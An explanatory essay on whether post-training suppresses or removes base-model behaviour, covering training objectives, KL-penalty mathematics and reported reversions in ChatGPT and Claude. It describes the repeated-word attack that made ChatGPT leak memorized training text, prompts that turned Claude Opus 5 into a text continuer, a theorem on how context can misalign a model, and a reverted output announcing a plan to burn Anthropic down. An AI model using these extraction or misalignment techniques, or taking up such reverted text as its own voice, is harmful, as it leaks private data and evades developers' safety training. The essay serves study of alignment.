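# Does post-training suppress or remove base-model behavior?

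## What post-training does to a base model, and the two readings

Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude in two main phases. In pretraining, they train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The result is a base model. In post-training, they train the base model further until it behaves as an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests.

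Occasionally a finished assistant stops responding as an assistant and produces text like a base model's, such as part of a web page or some computer code. Researchers disagree about how to interpret these slips. On one reading, the base model is still present inside the assistant, and post-training only suppresses it. On the other, post-training has changed the base model so much that the old behavior is gone, and the slip only resembles it.

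### From text predictor to assistant

A base model is a conditional probability distribution over text. Given some text x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying these probabilities along a continuation y gives the probability p₀(y|x) of the whole continuation. The distribution has no built-in roles for a person who asks and a machine that answers. Given a question, a base model may well continue with another question, because questions often follow one another in the training text.

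Predicting text well still requires substantial abilities. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To continue it correctly, the network needs some way to multiply. To continue a forum thread, it needs some model of the people posting there, including their aims and writing styles. The essay calls these modeled characters personas.

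A base model can serve as a crude assistant without further training. A developer writes a transcript in which a character called "Assistant" helps a series of users, adds a new question at the end, and samples the continuation. The most likely continuation is a helpful answer. Much of the later argument depends on how much post-training adds to this crude assistant.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns to predict the next token, but now from example dialogues with good answers, and training minimizes the average of −log p(y|x) over those answers. The dialogues use a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show whose turn it is. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) measured how much SFT can install in a small model from OLMo 2, a family whose developers publish their training data. The SFT data contained about 0.65 billion tokens,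 compared with four trillion in pretraining. The phrase "as an AI language model" appeared roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens in the SFT data, and 0.28 times per billion in a close stand-in for the pretraining text.

The base model had learned plenty of language about chatbots, but it mostly wrote about them in the third person. For every 100 continuations that mentioned an AI in the third person, about six had an AI speaking as "I", compared with 195 for the finished assistant.

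Preference training comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the language model toward answers that this second network scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but trains the language model on them directly. Many developers then add reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which a program verifies the answer to a maths problem or runs the model's code against tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a full sequence of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

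The training stages after SFT can change behavior a good deal. When Šekrst told the OLMo 2 model to ignore its guidelines and say plainly whether it was conscious, it answered yes in 3 of 25 samples after SFT and in 19 of 25 at the end of training. Both DPO and reinforcement learning took place between those two measurements, so the counts don't show which of them caused the increase.

Reinforcement learning on language models usually includes a brake, and the brake needs a measure of distance between two models. That measure is the KL divergence. For each possible output, take the logarithm of how much more probable the new model makes it than the old one did, then average over what the new model actually produces:

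KL(q ‖ p₀) = Σ q(y|x) log [ q(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ]

Suppose a base model answers some prompt in an assistant's manner 1 percent of the time, and the tuned model does so 90 percent of the time. If nothing else differs, the divergence from the tuned model to the base model is about 3.8 in natural-log units, and the divergence in the opposite direction is about 2.2. Both are zero if the models behave identically. Training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the first divergence, so a larger β holds the tuned model closer to the base model.

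KL divergence measures how far post-training has moved the model's outputs, not what changed inside the network. It could be large even if the base model were fully intact and an added mechanism were very effectively suppressing its behavior.

### Suppression, removal and the case between

If post-training suppresses a base behavior, the computations behind it stay in the weights but produce it less often. This requires a gate, a mechanism that determines from the context whether the behavior appears. The chat template is an obvious candidate for the signal that controls the gate.

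Removal is harder to define, because a neural network can relearn almost anything. A behavior is best counted as removed when restoring it takes at least as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. Reshaping falls between suppression and removal. The computations persist in altered form, and the behavior that comes back differs from the base model's.

Research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model lose particular knowledge, also has to distinguish suppression from removal, but uses different criteria. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as concealed if some prompt, password or trigger recovers it with the weights unchanged, and as erased if none does, even where light fine-tuning restores part of it. Judged by how much training it takes to restore the knowledge, many of those "erased" cases would count as suppressed or reshaped,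 since light fine-tuning takes much less training than teaching the knowledge from scratch. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) requires that the knowledge be unrecoverable from the network's hidden representations as well as from its outputs, and argues that existing methods mostly suppress it in the outputs. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also has a middle category, in which training weakens the knowledge internally but leaves it partly recoverable.

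These definitions can give different results for the same model, so saying that post-training "removes" something means little without naming the test.

It also matters what is being suppressed or removed. A base model has knowledge (facts about the world), skills (multiplication, or imitating a forum post) and dispositions (the things it does by default). It also has an overall output distribution, meaning its probabilities for every continuation of every text. Post-training can affect each of these differently. When Šekrst asked the finished OLMo 2 assistant for a diary entry "as yourself", it described a human day in 24 of 25 samples, with river walks and birdsong. When asked for the diary of a fictional AI, it produced AI content in 12 of 25. The assistant thus showed the skill of writing as an AI in about half the samples that called for it, but it had no disposition to write that way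 as itself.

The whole distribution is a special case, because any training that has an effect shifts some probabilities. The open questions are how far the distribution moved and whether some context brings the old one back.

### Who has held what

The best-known early claim is the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a few examples should be enough to align a model. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 chosen prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference training or reinforcement learning.

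Human judges compared the model's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, Google's Bard's in 58 percent, and those of an OpenAI model trained with RLHF in 65 percent. The thousand examples contained no multi-turn dialogue, yet the model could hold a conversation, and adding 30 dialogues to the examples sharply improved its conversations.

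Those systems are long out of date, but it was striking how little training LIMA needed. That finding concerns the assistant's manner, though, and human preference is a poor gauge of skill. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed this by training one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. The first scored 14.7 percent on a maths test and the second 46.5 percent, yet GPT-4o, judging with the LIMA team's own prompt, preferred the first model's maths answers 84 percent of the time.

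In the same experiments, formatting errors largely levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that a model fine-tuned for multi-step reasoning was better than its base model at learning and using news from after its training cutoff. They concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

This dispute is partly about definitions, since the original claim never defined "knowledge" or "capability". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces those terms with a quantity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with access to the model's weights. The program can contain a prompt, training data or weight changes, so all three can be measured on the same scale. The hypothesis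 then becomes the claim that short programs are enough for many hard tasks.

A short program is often enough to get good performance from a base model. One of 4,358 bits, roughly half a kilobyte, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2 percent on school maths, while none of the unadapted base models tested got past 30 percent. Reaching a base model's best performance took far longer programs, up to several gigabytes in one case. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little further difference. This may partly reflect direct practice, because developers had included training data for the maths and instruction-following tests in post-training. It is still plausible that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training shortens the program needed to reach it.

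Removal can be defined with the same measure. A base behavior is gone from an assistant if the shortest program that restores it is no shorter than the shortest one that would install it in a model without it. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so researchers can only set an upper limit on its length with the programs they find. An experiment can therefore refute removal by finding a short program that restores the behavior, but it can never quite prove removal.

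Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, is often cited in this debate as a critic of the superficial view. His Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* nevertheless defends the idea that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviors already latent in the base model, and he applies this even to reinforcement learning. He rejects the word "superficial" and the lesson that a few thousand examples are all anyone needs. One of his team's models rose from 35 to 48 on an average of post-training tests with most of its pretraining unchanged. He grants that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

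Varun Singh, who leads pretraining at the developer Arcee AI, went further in AI Engineer's *The Base Model is Dead* (2026), arguing that reinforcement learning has itself become a source of capability since the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025. Singh also reported that one Chinese laboratory splits its computing about evenly between pretraining and post-training, which makes it hard to keep describing post-training as a light finishing touch. Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. In one study, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining text. In another, small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the ability from scratch.

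Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the name of the method cannot settle such cases. SFT on demonstrations from a stronger model may teach a network something it could not do before, and reinforcement learning under a tight KL constraint may only make its existing answers more frequent. They ask whether a behavior lay within the model's "accessible support", meaning what it could practically produce with a limited budget of sampling and search. The practical limit matters because a language model gives nearly every string of text some probability above zero. For the same reason, an assistant's ability in principle to emit base-like text is not evidence of suppression.

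All these positions concern what post-training adds or brings forward. Suppression and removal concern what happens to the behavior it pushes aside, and answering one question doesn't settle the other. Post-training might teach a new skill and leave the old text predictor intact, or it might only amplify existing behavior and still destroy some neglected ability. So proving the superficial alignment hypothesis would not by itself show that post-training suppresses base-model behavior rather than removing it.

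*The persona selection model*, by Marks and colleagues, proposes that pretraining teaches the network a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what "the Assistant" is like. Post-training then works as evidence. Each training example raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the response and lowers the weight of those that predicted something else. The result is still a distribution, which the context of a conversation can shift again. Under this model, the way to predict an AI assistant's behavior is to ask what the Assistant character would do.

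Taken literally, this is a theory of suppression, because updating on evidence makes the other personas less probable without deleting them. Marks and colleagues do not take it quite literally. They allow that post-training teaches new things, such as Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, which no character in the pretraining text could have known. They leave open whether the Assistant persona accounts for everything an assistant does, and they accept that a model sometimes falls out of character altogether. They consider the strict version, on which fine-tuning only conditions a predictor on new evidence, somewhat too strong, partly because a small share of the internal features in post-trained models has no counterpart in the base model. They say post-training "refines" the Assistant persona, which could include reshaping it.

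### "Base model" is now a blurred term

Few recent base models have seen only ordinary human text, as the description above assumes. Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes mid-training data as more specialized than the general mix, often including code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions and answers. Developers still call the result a base model because the training objective is still next-token prediction.

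According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the mid-training collection for OLMo 2 includes 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a set of language tasks rewritten as instructions. That is about 26 times the size of the SFT data that Šekrst counted for the same family, although each model trained on only a sample of the collection. Ettinger and colleagues say they included instruction data and reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training to prepare the model for post-training. Singh points out that the pretraining recipe for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra includes data labelled as SFT.

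Chatbot text also gets into pretraining data unintentionally, through the web. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' outputs, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively uncontaminated. Microsoft AI (2026), however, used no synthetic data in pretraining MAI-Thinking-1 and tried to filter AI-generated text out of its sources.

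Authors also draw the line between base model and post-training in different places. Lambert counts mid-training as part of post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used the last checkpoint of the first training stage, before mid-training, as their base models.

Because of this blurring, a recent base model may answer a question helpfully by itself, so comparing it with its assistant version understates the total effect of training on instructions. And when a recent assistant reverts to "base" behavior, its output may include chatbot transcripts, which an observer could easily mistake for leftover traces of the assistant. Exposure to such transcripts is not enough to make a base model act as an assistant, though. The OLMo 2 base model had seen them in pretraining, and 74 percent of its first-person AI statements came when Šekrst asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. The rate was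 0.8 percent under a bare question.

### What each reading predicts

Five kinds of test are relevant to the dispute. The last, recovery training, teaches a model to return to assistant behavior after its own text has gone wrong.

| Test | If suppressed | If reshaped | If removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, weights unchanged | Some context brings back text that closely matches the base model's | Base-like text returns, with measurable differences | No context brings it back |
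| Weight comparison | A small change, and undoing part of it restores the behavior | A change that reaches the weights behind the behavior, and undoing it restores the behavior in part | The weights behind the behavior no longer support it |
| Feature comparison | The same internal features, active less often | Shared features with altered roles | Base features with no counterpart |
| Further training | Return after very little data | Quick return of an altered version | Return as slow as in a model that never had it |
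| Recovery training | A few examples teach a way back that works for many kinds of slip, and the base text stays reachable by other routes | A way back that carries over to some kinds of slip | No common base state to return from, so each kind of failure needs its own training |

The five rows give evidence of different strength. A prompt that brings out base-model behavior is good evidence that some of it survived, but failing to find one may only mean that nobody tried the right prompt. Weight comparison is weaker evidence, because a small change in the weights can destroy a behavior while a large change elsewhere leaves it intact. Recovery training is the most indirect, since it measures how easily a model leaves the base-like state, which is only weak evidence of what that state is.

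The further-training test matches the definition of removal most closely, but it requires a comparison model that never had the behavior. Researchers can build one for a single fact or a narrow skill, but not for the general habit of continuing text, because a model without that habit would hardly be a language model.

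## Reports of deployed models reverting to base-like text

Prompting is the easiest of these tests for outsiders to run, because it doesn't require changing the weights. The tester finds an input that makes a finished assistant write like a base model, then has to work out how closely the output matches what the base model would have written. Two cases are documented well enough to examine in detail, one with ChatGPT in 2023 and one with Claude in 2026.

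### ChatGPT in 2023

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) studied how much training text an outsider could get a language model to reproduce word for word. They counted output as memorized if at least 50 tokens in a row also appeared in nine terabytes of web text they assembled. Matches of that length almost never happen by chance. In news articles written after the datasets were compiled, the longest overlap they found, excluding quotations, was 25 tokens.

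Researchers extracted memorized training text from base models simply by supplying a few words from Wikipedia and letting the model continue. This failed on gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model they studied, because it answered the snippets instead of continuing them. Only 0.02 percent of its output tokens belonged to memorized passages. When they asked it to repeat a single word endlessly, it did so several hundred times and then produced unrelated text. Much of this was nonsense, but some was copied from novels, code, research papers and people's email signatures. The rate of memorized text rose about 150-fold. With $200 in queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters.

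For those passages, the evidence for suppression is about as strong as a prompting test can provide. The weights never changed, and a model could not reproduce a website's terms of service by chance. A follow-up test showed how well the assistant's ordinary behavior had hidden the memorized text. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered and gave the chat model all but the last 50 tokens of each as a normal message. It supplied the missing ending in 3.5 percent of cases. A sibling model with some post-training but no training for conversation, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, supplied it in 75 percent.

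However, the test cannot show how much of the base model's memory survived, because all 1,000 passages were ones the chat model had already produced. Anything post-training had erased could not have been in the sample. OpenAI had not released the base model, so the test used the sibling instead. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025), researchers could extract considerably less pretraining code from code models after fine-tuning. That drop is hard to interpret because they prompted the models with the opening of each passage, a method that had missed over 90 percent of the passages ChatGPT was known to have memorized.

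Nasr and colleagues suspected that repeating a word has this effect because it imitates the marker that separates documents in pretraining data. A model learns to ignore everything before that marker and start afresh. They found some support in LLaMA 7B, an open base model, where the internal signals for a much-repeated word came to resemble those for the marker that begins a text.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, later worked out a mechanism, mainly in LLaMA-2. These networks use a process called attention to draw information from earlier tokens, and the first token usually gets a disproportionate share of the attention. An early layer marks the first token, and a later neuron responds by greatly enlarging that token's internal representation. But the early layer also marks every token in a long run of identical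 tokens. They also proved that, as the number of repetitions grows, the representation of the last token approaches that of the same token with nothing before it.

In a chatbot, having no preceding text would mean having no instruction or chat template. This fits a context-dependent gate, in which the network falls back on general text once the signs of a conversation lose their influence. LLaMA 7B had no assistant training and also diverged, though it emitted no training text, so divergence is not itself a failure of post-training. The internal evidence all comes from open models, so applying it to ChatGPT is an inference.

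Google has since repeated the test on its own models. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), that model family diverged about 59 percent of the time, but only about 0.2 percent of the resulting text counted as memorized. The newer Gemini models memorize much less than their predecessors in general. An assistant can evidently diverge often while reproducing almost no memorized text, so it may have reverted to base-like text even when none of its output is memorized.

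By August 2023, other people had accidentally found the same trick and posted the strange results without realizing that they contained training data. Only a comparison with a reference text showed that the output included training data, and the reports from 2026 include no such comparison.

### Claude in July and August 2026

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 2026. Within days, users were sharing cases in which the model continued a user's message instead of answering it. The psychology researcher Luke Nicholls (2026), in *What Claude Saw Below*, traces the first posts to July 27 and says the behavior was largely confined to Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The triggers were messages that stopped where more text seemed to be coming, or that contained only certain formatting marks from the start or middle of a document.

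The best measurements come from a hobbyist's blog, Austin's Nerdy Things (2026). The blogger had Claude itself run 649 requests through Amazon's cloud service and 720 through Anthropic's own programming interface (API). An OpenAI model then reviewed the findings and rejected two of them. The method is unusual, but the raw responses are public. Ten identical requests produced responses of 17 to 4,867 tokens, including short stories, technical specifications and invented interviews.

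Some responses began in the middle of a word. To test whether hidden formatting from Anthropic's software had leaked into the output, the blogger sent a document header that broke off after a complete word. The model extended that word into a longer one. Leaked formatting could not have depended on the exact characters in the message, so the model must have been continuing the user's text.

The model did not continue every unfinished text. When an ordinary sentence stopped mid-word, it pointed out in all 12 trials that the message seemed incomplete, but when a title inside a document header stopped mid-word, it finished the title. The system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation) also affected the results. Without one, the model responded to a formatting mark alone with a document in 7 to 10 of every 12 requests. With a line explaining that Claude was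 chatting with a user through a messaging interface, it did so in 0 of 24. With a generic line calling it a helpful assistant, it still produced documents in 9 of 12 requests, but in only 1 of 12 when it was also allowed to reason before answering.

This looks a lot like a gate, since the weights stayed the same and one sentence of context determined whether the model behaved as an assistant or as a text predictor. But the API presents every message as a turn in a conversation, so the chat template alone cannot have kept the model in the assistant role.

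Nicholls collected several hundred outputs, mostly through Claude's ordinary web interface. Many resembled base-model text, starting mid-sentence, switching between speakers without labels, and changing genre or even language partway through. One was a rejection letter from a psychiatry journal for a study Nicholls had never conducted. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, concluded that the trick was essentially a way to use Claude as a base model, and reported that prompting techniques from before ChatGPT worked well on it.

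### Traces of post-training in the reverted text

If post-training had only suppressed the base model and left it intact, the reverted text should show no trace of post-training. The argument against intact suppression rests on apparent traces in the Claude outputs. Each trace is stronger evidence the less likely it would be to appear in the base model's text.

Claude's verbal habits are the most obvious. Nicholls found favorites such as "load-bearing" and "genuinely" even where the model was writing as the user, and *Opus 5 Glitch Text* reports the same habits, though nobody seems to have counted the phrases. One commenter on that post disagreed and thought the text sounded much more human than usual.

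Even a careful count would not settle much, because a recent base model was probably trained on a lot of chatbot text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5 lists text generated by language models and chats from users who allow their use, but does not separate pretraining data from post-training data. If enough of Claude's writing went into pretraining, the base model could produce Claude's pet phrases without any post-training, especially in a context formatted as a conversation with Claude.

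A narrow choice of subject is harder to attribute to pretraining data. In 160 early responses, Austin's Nerdy Things found that 8.75 percent of first lines contained a word beginning with "cartograph". Mapmakers cannot be nearly that common in web text. When the blogger supplied an unfinished title about a cartographer, all 12 samples completed it with something missing or unmade, such as "Absence" or "Vanished". None of 24 samples did so for the same kind of title about a cobbler. This suggests that the reverted model was drawing on a much narrower range than the pretraining text, though the base model may have the same bias when given almost nothing to continue.

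The outputs also dwelt on delusion, suicide and attempts to talk Claude out of its rules. Safety training covers all these subjects, but they are the least informative of the supposed traces. The context explains a lot, since Nicholls studies delusions associated with AI and the input included Claude's saved memories of that work. People using an API, with no saved memories, reported similar themes on LessWrong, and one suggested that the text came from a safety-oriented stage of post-training. But a commenter who had seen almost no other themes conceded that asking for a transcript might have skewed the results. The blogger, who used neither memories nor a worded prompt, mostly got fiction, essays and technical documents.

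Claude's behavior as a character is another possible trace of post-training. When Claude appeared as itself in a scene about a harmful request, Nicholls never saw it comply, but the text often ended with the request, which is not quite a refusal. A base model familiar with Claude might also write the character that way. In addition, 10.7 percent of Nicholls's requests to Anthropic's API ended in a refusal signal that withheld text the model had already generated. Those stops probably came from an external filter, in which case they aren't evidence about the model's weights.

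The two main observers disagree about whether the safety training stayed active. Austin's Nerdy Things argues that it did, citing a long unprompted dialogue in which the model maintained that removing a model's constraints does not liberate it. Nicholls disagrees, having also seen an output in which Claude, apparently in its own voice, announced a plan to burn Anthropic to the ground and ended with the words "That's not mine."

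Many of the riskiest responses that Nicholls collected ended like this, with a short passage disowning what came before. Often the speaker changed to a simulated Nicholls, who presented the earlier text as part of a novel and asked for comments. Responses also tended to become safer as they went on. Post-training seems the likelier source of these endings. A base model could write one, but there is no obvious reason why it would do so often, or mainly after dangerous material. Post-training may have instilled a general habit of recovering from bad text, which developers can also train deliberately.

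Even so, the endings are compatible with suppression if the suppression can resume partway through a response. The opening might then be pure base-model text, with the assistant writing the ending. Claude's phrases in the opening lines would be harder to explain this way. One commenter on *Opus 5 Glitch Text* proposed that the base mode is real but imperfect, with some of the assistant's traits leaking into it. That may well be right, but if those traits appear whenever the old behavior returns, the base model did not survive unchanged.

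Another explanation, which requires no base mode, is that the model loses track of whose turn it is. In two of the blogger's runs, it wrote a message from an imaginary user, opened a reasoning section and then answered the message as if it were real. As Nicholls points out, post-training exposes a model to vast numbers of user messages, so writing one need not draw on anything that post-training suppressed. Users also often paste documents into chats, which could account for the stories and specifications. This would explain the mixture of styles, but nobody has tested it against the alternatives.

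Some users suspected that Claude was leaking other people's conversations. Nicholls considers this extremely unlikely, since the supposed users in the outputs wrote in Claude's style and the outputs contained details of Nicholls's own life.

The reports are also a poor sample because people post the outputs that startle them. A commenter on *Opus 5 Glitch Text* pointed out that people share safety material more readily than recipes. One user got the behavior about 70 percent of the time, while another failed in more than 30 attempts on the web interface and then succeeded through the API. Nicholls could no longer trigger it reliably on Opus 5 after August 2, possibly because Anthropic had patched it.

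Anthropic appears to have published no explanation of the reported behavior. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which predates the reports, mentions that internal users had noticed occasional "glitchy" sequences, often with a temporary change of language. It gives no cause and does not describe the model continuing a user's message.

### The missing measurement

Someone with both sets of weights could replace much of this argument with a calculation. For a context x that triggers reversion, they would collect every response y that the assistant gives, not only the strange ones, and score each under both the post-trained model q and the base model p₀. The average of log q(y|x) − log p₀(y|x) estimates KL(q‖p₀) in that context. If reversion restores the base model, this average should be close to zero and far below its value for ordinary assistant answers. Plotting the difference token by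 token would also show where the two models differ. A gap that opens only at the closing disavowals would suggest that assistant behavior returned partway through the response, while one that appears at Claude's characteristic phrases from the first line onward would suggest reshaping.

The average could still hide a collapse in variety. Suppose the reverted model wrote only the kinds of story that make up 1 percent of the base model's output, but wrote them exactly as the base model does. The divergence over an entire story would be log 100, or about 4.6 nats, which is barely detectable when averaged over a thousand tokens. Researchers would therefore also need to sample from the base model in the same context and score those samples under the reverted model, which would give the missing kinds of story very low probabilities.

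The chat template complicates the comparison because a base model may never have seen its special markers. Scoring the text with and without the markers would show how much they matter. Sampling the base model inside the chat format and counting Claude's phrases would also directly test whether pretraining data can account for those phrases.

The people who reported the 2026 episode couldn't do any of this because they didn't have the Opus 5 base model. Anthropic presumably could, since its researchers have worked with the base versions of other Claude models. For example, they quoted a completion from the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they proposed the persona selection model.

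## What the mathematics of the training objective predicts

Even without access to the weights of the base or post-trained model, we can calculate what comparing the two models would show if post-training maximized its objective perfectly. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, this calculation has an exact answer, which favors suppression over removal.

### The optimum is a reweighted base model

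Take a fixed prompt, and let r(y) be the reward for a response y. Training searches for the distribution q with the highest average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model p₀. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, first consider what happens without the penalty. The best distribution then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. With the penalty, the best distribution is

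q*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

The proof takes only a few lines, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version of it. Both parts of the objective are averages over q, so they fit under one sum:

Σ q(y) [ r(y) − β log( q(y)/p₀(y) ) ] = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q*)

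The term β log Z doesn't depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest only when q equals q*.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and q* is the posterior. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1. Then exp(r(y)) is that probability, and q* is the starting model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes alignment in general as conditioning a pretrained model on evidence about what people prefer. The persona selection model describes post-training in much the same way, but with a distribution over personas instead of whole texts.

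Because exp(r(y)/β) is positive for any finite reward, every response that the starting model could give keeps some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a theorem to this effect. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another also gives their relative odds:

q*(y₁)/q*(y₂) = p₀(y₁)/p₀(y₂) · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β )

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if two responses earn the same reward, ideal training leaves their odds relative to each other unchanged, whatever the value of β. Anyone who knew the rewards could divide out their effect and recover the whole original distribution, so an ideally trained model has lost none of it.

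An absolute prohibition, however, reduces the probability of the prohibited text to zero. Korbak and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never curse, which means that any text with a curse in it has a reward of minus infinity. All other texts keep their relative odds. A learned reward model gives finite scores, so training with it can make a response rarer without making it impossible.

### Partway through a response

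Suppose the model has already written an opening s, and let c be a possible continuation. The optimum gives that continuation the probability

q*(c|s) = p₀(c|s) · exp(r(s,c)/β) / Σ p₀(c′|s) · exp(r(s,c′)/β)

where the sum runs over all continuations c′. If every continuation of s earns the same reward, the exponential factor is the same everywhere and cancels, which leaves q*(c|s) = p₀(c|s). Training may have made the opening a million times rarer, but after that opening the ideal model continues exactly as the starting model would.

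This could explain reversion. If a reward model gave the same bad score to every response that begins in the middle of someone else's document, training against it would make such beginnings very rare but leave whatever follows them unchanged. If an odd prompt or an unlucky sample then produced such a beginning, the model would continue with pure base-model text.

Exactly equal rewards are unlikely in practice, though. If the rewards for different continuations differ by at most d, the optimum's probability for any continuation stays within a factor of exp(d/β) of the original. A reward difference of 0.01 allows a change of about 11 percent when β is 0.1, but a change by a factor of about 22,000 when β is 0.001. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports using a β of 0.001 for training on school maths problems.

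Unequal rewards can also make a model return to its usual behavior more often. Suppose the starting model returns to a helpful answer 1 percent of the time after a strange opening, and the reward for returning is 3β higher than the reward for carrying on. The ideal model then returns about 17 percent of the time. Training could have produced the disavowals at the end of some of Claude's reverted outputs in this way, by making an existing behavior more likely.

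*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) finds a similar result by looking at the training signal instead of the optimum. Young assumes a harm score for the complete response and tracks how the expected harm changes with each token. The training signal at each position depends on how strongly the token chosen there affects the expected harm. Once the opening has settled whether the response will be harmful, later tokens don't affect the score, so their positions contribute no signal. Young uses this to explain an earlier finding that safety-trained models differ from their base models mainly in the first few tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for SFT and DPO using a different argument.

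The later text can still change without a training signal of its own, because a network uses the same weights at every position and an update that alters the openings can also shift what follows. In an appendix, Young predicts that the later text of an aligned model will differ somewhat from the base model's, but in ways unrelated to harm. Claude's pet phrases in otherwise base-like text might be a side effect of this kind, which would count as reshaping. Young's analysis assumes a fixed, known harm score and a single response, whereas real reward models make errors that could produce stray training signals at any position.

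### How context can bring a behavior back

The cancellation result applies only after the unusual opening has appeared. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked how much text a user would have to supply to bring out a rare behavior. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behavior, such as politeness. A model's behavior in a given context is the expected score of its next sentence. They then write the model's distribution over whole texts as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

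P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

The bad component has weight α before the model receives any text. After a text s, its odds become α/(1 − α) multiplied by P₋(s)/P₊(s). A prompt that is much more likely under the bad component than under the good one therefore makes the model behave more like the bad component.

The main theorem requires α to be above zero. The bad component must also stay bad in every context, with an expected score no higher than some negative number γ. Finally, the two components must remain distinguishable: each new sentence drawn from P₋ must, on average, raise the log odds in its favor by more than a fixed amount b. Under these assumptions, some prompt with a length of

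(1/b) · ( log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4 )

sentences brings the expected score below γ + ε, for any positive ε. The length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. If training makes the bad component a thousand times rarer, the bound rises by only about 6.9/b sentences.

Under somewhat stronger assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove that starting with a fixed aligning prompt increases the length of the prompt needed to misalign the model, roughly in proportion to the length of the aligning prompt. The model's well-behaved replies have a similar effect during a conversation. This fits the finding that one line about a messaging interface stopped Claude from reverting, although the formatting marks that triggered the reversions were much shorter than a sentence.

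The proof doesn't depend on the behavior being harmful. It also applies if the score is high for assistant-like replies and low for raw text continuation. In that case the gate would need no separate mechanism, because the model's ordinary inference about the type of text in its context would serve as the gate.

Suppose a base model shows some behavior 2 percent of the time, and the reward for it is 7β lower than for the alternatives. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the behavior by exp(−7), which takes them from about 2 in 100 to about 1.9 in 100,000. Now suppose each sentence of context multiplies those odds by five.

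| Sentences of favorable context | Odds in the base model | Odds after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.000019 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.0023 |
| 6 | 319 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 1,594 | 1.5 |

The behavior becomes more likely than not after three sentences in the base model and after seven in the trained model. If its original probability had been exactly zero, no amount of context would have produced it, because multiplying zero by five gives zero.

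The example assumes that the penalty stays at 7β however much the context favors the behavior. Developers can make the penalty grow with the context by training on adversarial conversations. If it grew by about 1.6β with each favorable sentence, it would cancel the fivefold increase, and the odds would never rise. The mixture model leaves this out because its components are fixed and only their weights respond to the text.

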